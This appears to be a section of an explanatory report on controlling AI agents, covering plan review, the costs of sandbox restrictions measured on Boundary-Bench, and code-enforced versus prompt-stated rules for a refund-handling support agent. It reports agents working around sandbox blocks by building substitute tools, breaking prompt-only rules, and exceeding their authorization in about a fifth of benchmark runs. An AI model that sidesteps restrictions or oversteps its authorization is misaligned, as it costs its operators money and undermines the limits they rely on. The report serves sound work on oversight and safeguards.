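Companies can help reviewers make better decisions, as well as asking them to make fewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists alternatives to simple approval, including reviewing an agent's plan before it starts and flagging irreversible actions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that plans may get more attention than single commands, though users may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the work they approve, which would rule out letting a manager approve refunds if their bonus depends on closing complaints quickly.

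### What enforcement costs

Enforced limits can also stop agents from doing useful work. Davidovich and colleagues measured this with Boundary-Bench, which has 89 programming tasks. They tested 12 agents, each a model paired with a harness, at three levels of restriction: none, no administrator rights, and the strictest policy, which also limits internet access and file changes. Each agent tried each task three times at each level.

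All 12 agents finished fewer tasks under the strictest policy, and all 12 cost more to run, but in very different proportions:

| Agent | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | −7.1 points | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | −18.0 points | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | −18.3 points | +21.4% |

Grok 4.5 had the largest rise in cost, from about $46 to $123 for running all the tasks once, but it still succeeded on 74.9% of attempts. GPT-5.6 Luna had the largest drop in success rate, to 53.9%, while its cost rose only from about $13 to $15.

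Agents seldom gave up when the policy blocked them. Most of the extra failures under the policy were runs that ran out of time, and most of the rest ended with a wrong solution. Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks with and without the strictest policy. Under the policy, its typical cost roughly tripled on both tasks. It succeeded as often as before on one task, in 84% of runs, but its success rate on the other fell from 90% to 29%. The extra money went on workarounds, as the model usually responded to a block by building the missing tools from source code or finding substitute data.

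Part of the loss came from seven tasks that the strictest policy made impossible. Six required the agent to install or configure something in a system folder it could not change. The seventh needed a file from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data that was not on the list of permitted addresses. Without these seven tasks, the losses fall to between 2.4 and 13.5 points.

Most of the remaining loss came from tasks whose standard solution no longer worked under the policy. Average success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 such tasks that still had a permitted solution. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked, it fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. A company can therefore also replay past work under new limits to see where much of the drop in success will occur.

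These figures don't establish how much restrictions reduce agents' performance in general. The tasks come from one benchmark, written for machines on which the agent could do anything. With three attempts per task, small differences between agents mean little, and scoring errors made the losses look slightly larger than they were. The study also didn't measure how many attacks the restrictions would stop, so it's unclear whether the protection justified the losses. The results are weak evidence about a narrow rule such as the refund limit, which blocks only one kind of payment.

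Hong and colleagues found no such loss when they enforced narrow rules. GPT-5 broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% of the airline tasks when the rules were only in the prompt. When code enforced them, violations were impossible by design, and the success rate was about the same (70%, up from 68%). The success rate rose from 59% to 72% for the in-car assistant and from 59% to 67% for the medical one.

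Two differences may explain why the studies disagree. The business tasks assumed that the agent would follow the rules, so blocking a violation often steered it towards the right answer. Hong and colleagues also returned an error identifying the rule the agent had broken, whereas Boundary-Bench gave agents no warning and only ordinary system errors. Telling an agent about its limits in the prompt might therefore reduce how much enforcement hurts its performance, though neither study tested this.

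### Where to draw the line

Hong and colleagues would use code to enforce every important rule it can express and leave the rest to models. They argue that even one leaked patient database may do a company unacceptable harm, and that most of the checks require few resources. On this view, it is an avoidable risk to rely on a model to remember that it can't cancel a flight that has already departed.

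Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* argues for relying more on a model's judgement. It describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure it for each new capability. Users who tire of permission prompts can switch off all the checks, which leaves them with less protection than an imperfect model reviewer would give.

The two positions suit different agents. A support agent has a few tools, and the shop can list most of the ways the agent could lose the shop's money. A coding agent can run almost any program, so nobody can list every harmful command in advance, and a strict sandbox may block much of its work. But some effects of a coding agent's commands, such as deleting a production database, are easy to name and hard to reverse. Agents exceeded their authorization in about a fifth of AuthorizationBench's runs, which is too often to leave such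 effects to the agent's judgement.

Under this approach, the systems that hold the shop's money and data enforce the $100 limit, control access to customers' orders, restrict where refunds can go and cap the daily total. The prompt can cover tone, how to question a doubtful complaint and when to offer less than the maximum, because a mistake in any of these can lose no more money than the enforced limits allow. Managers decide the larger refunds, which are few enough for them to read each request.

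If managers approve every $140 refund for a broken lamp, the shop may want to raise the agent's limit to $150. But Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, since it may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Before raising the limit, the shop should have someone other than those managers check a sample of the refunds to see whether the lamps were really broken.
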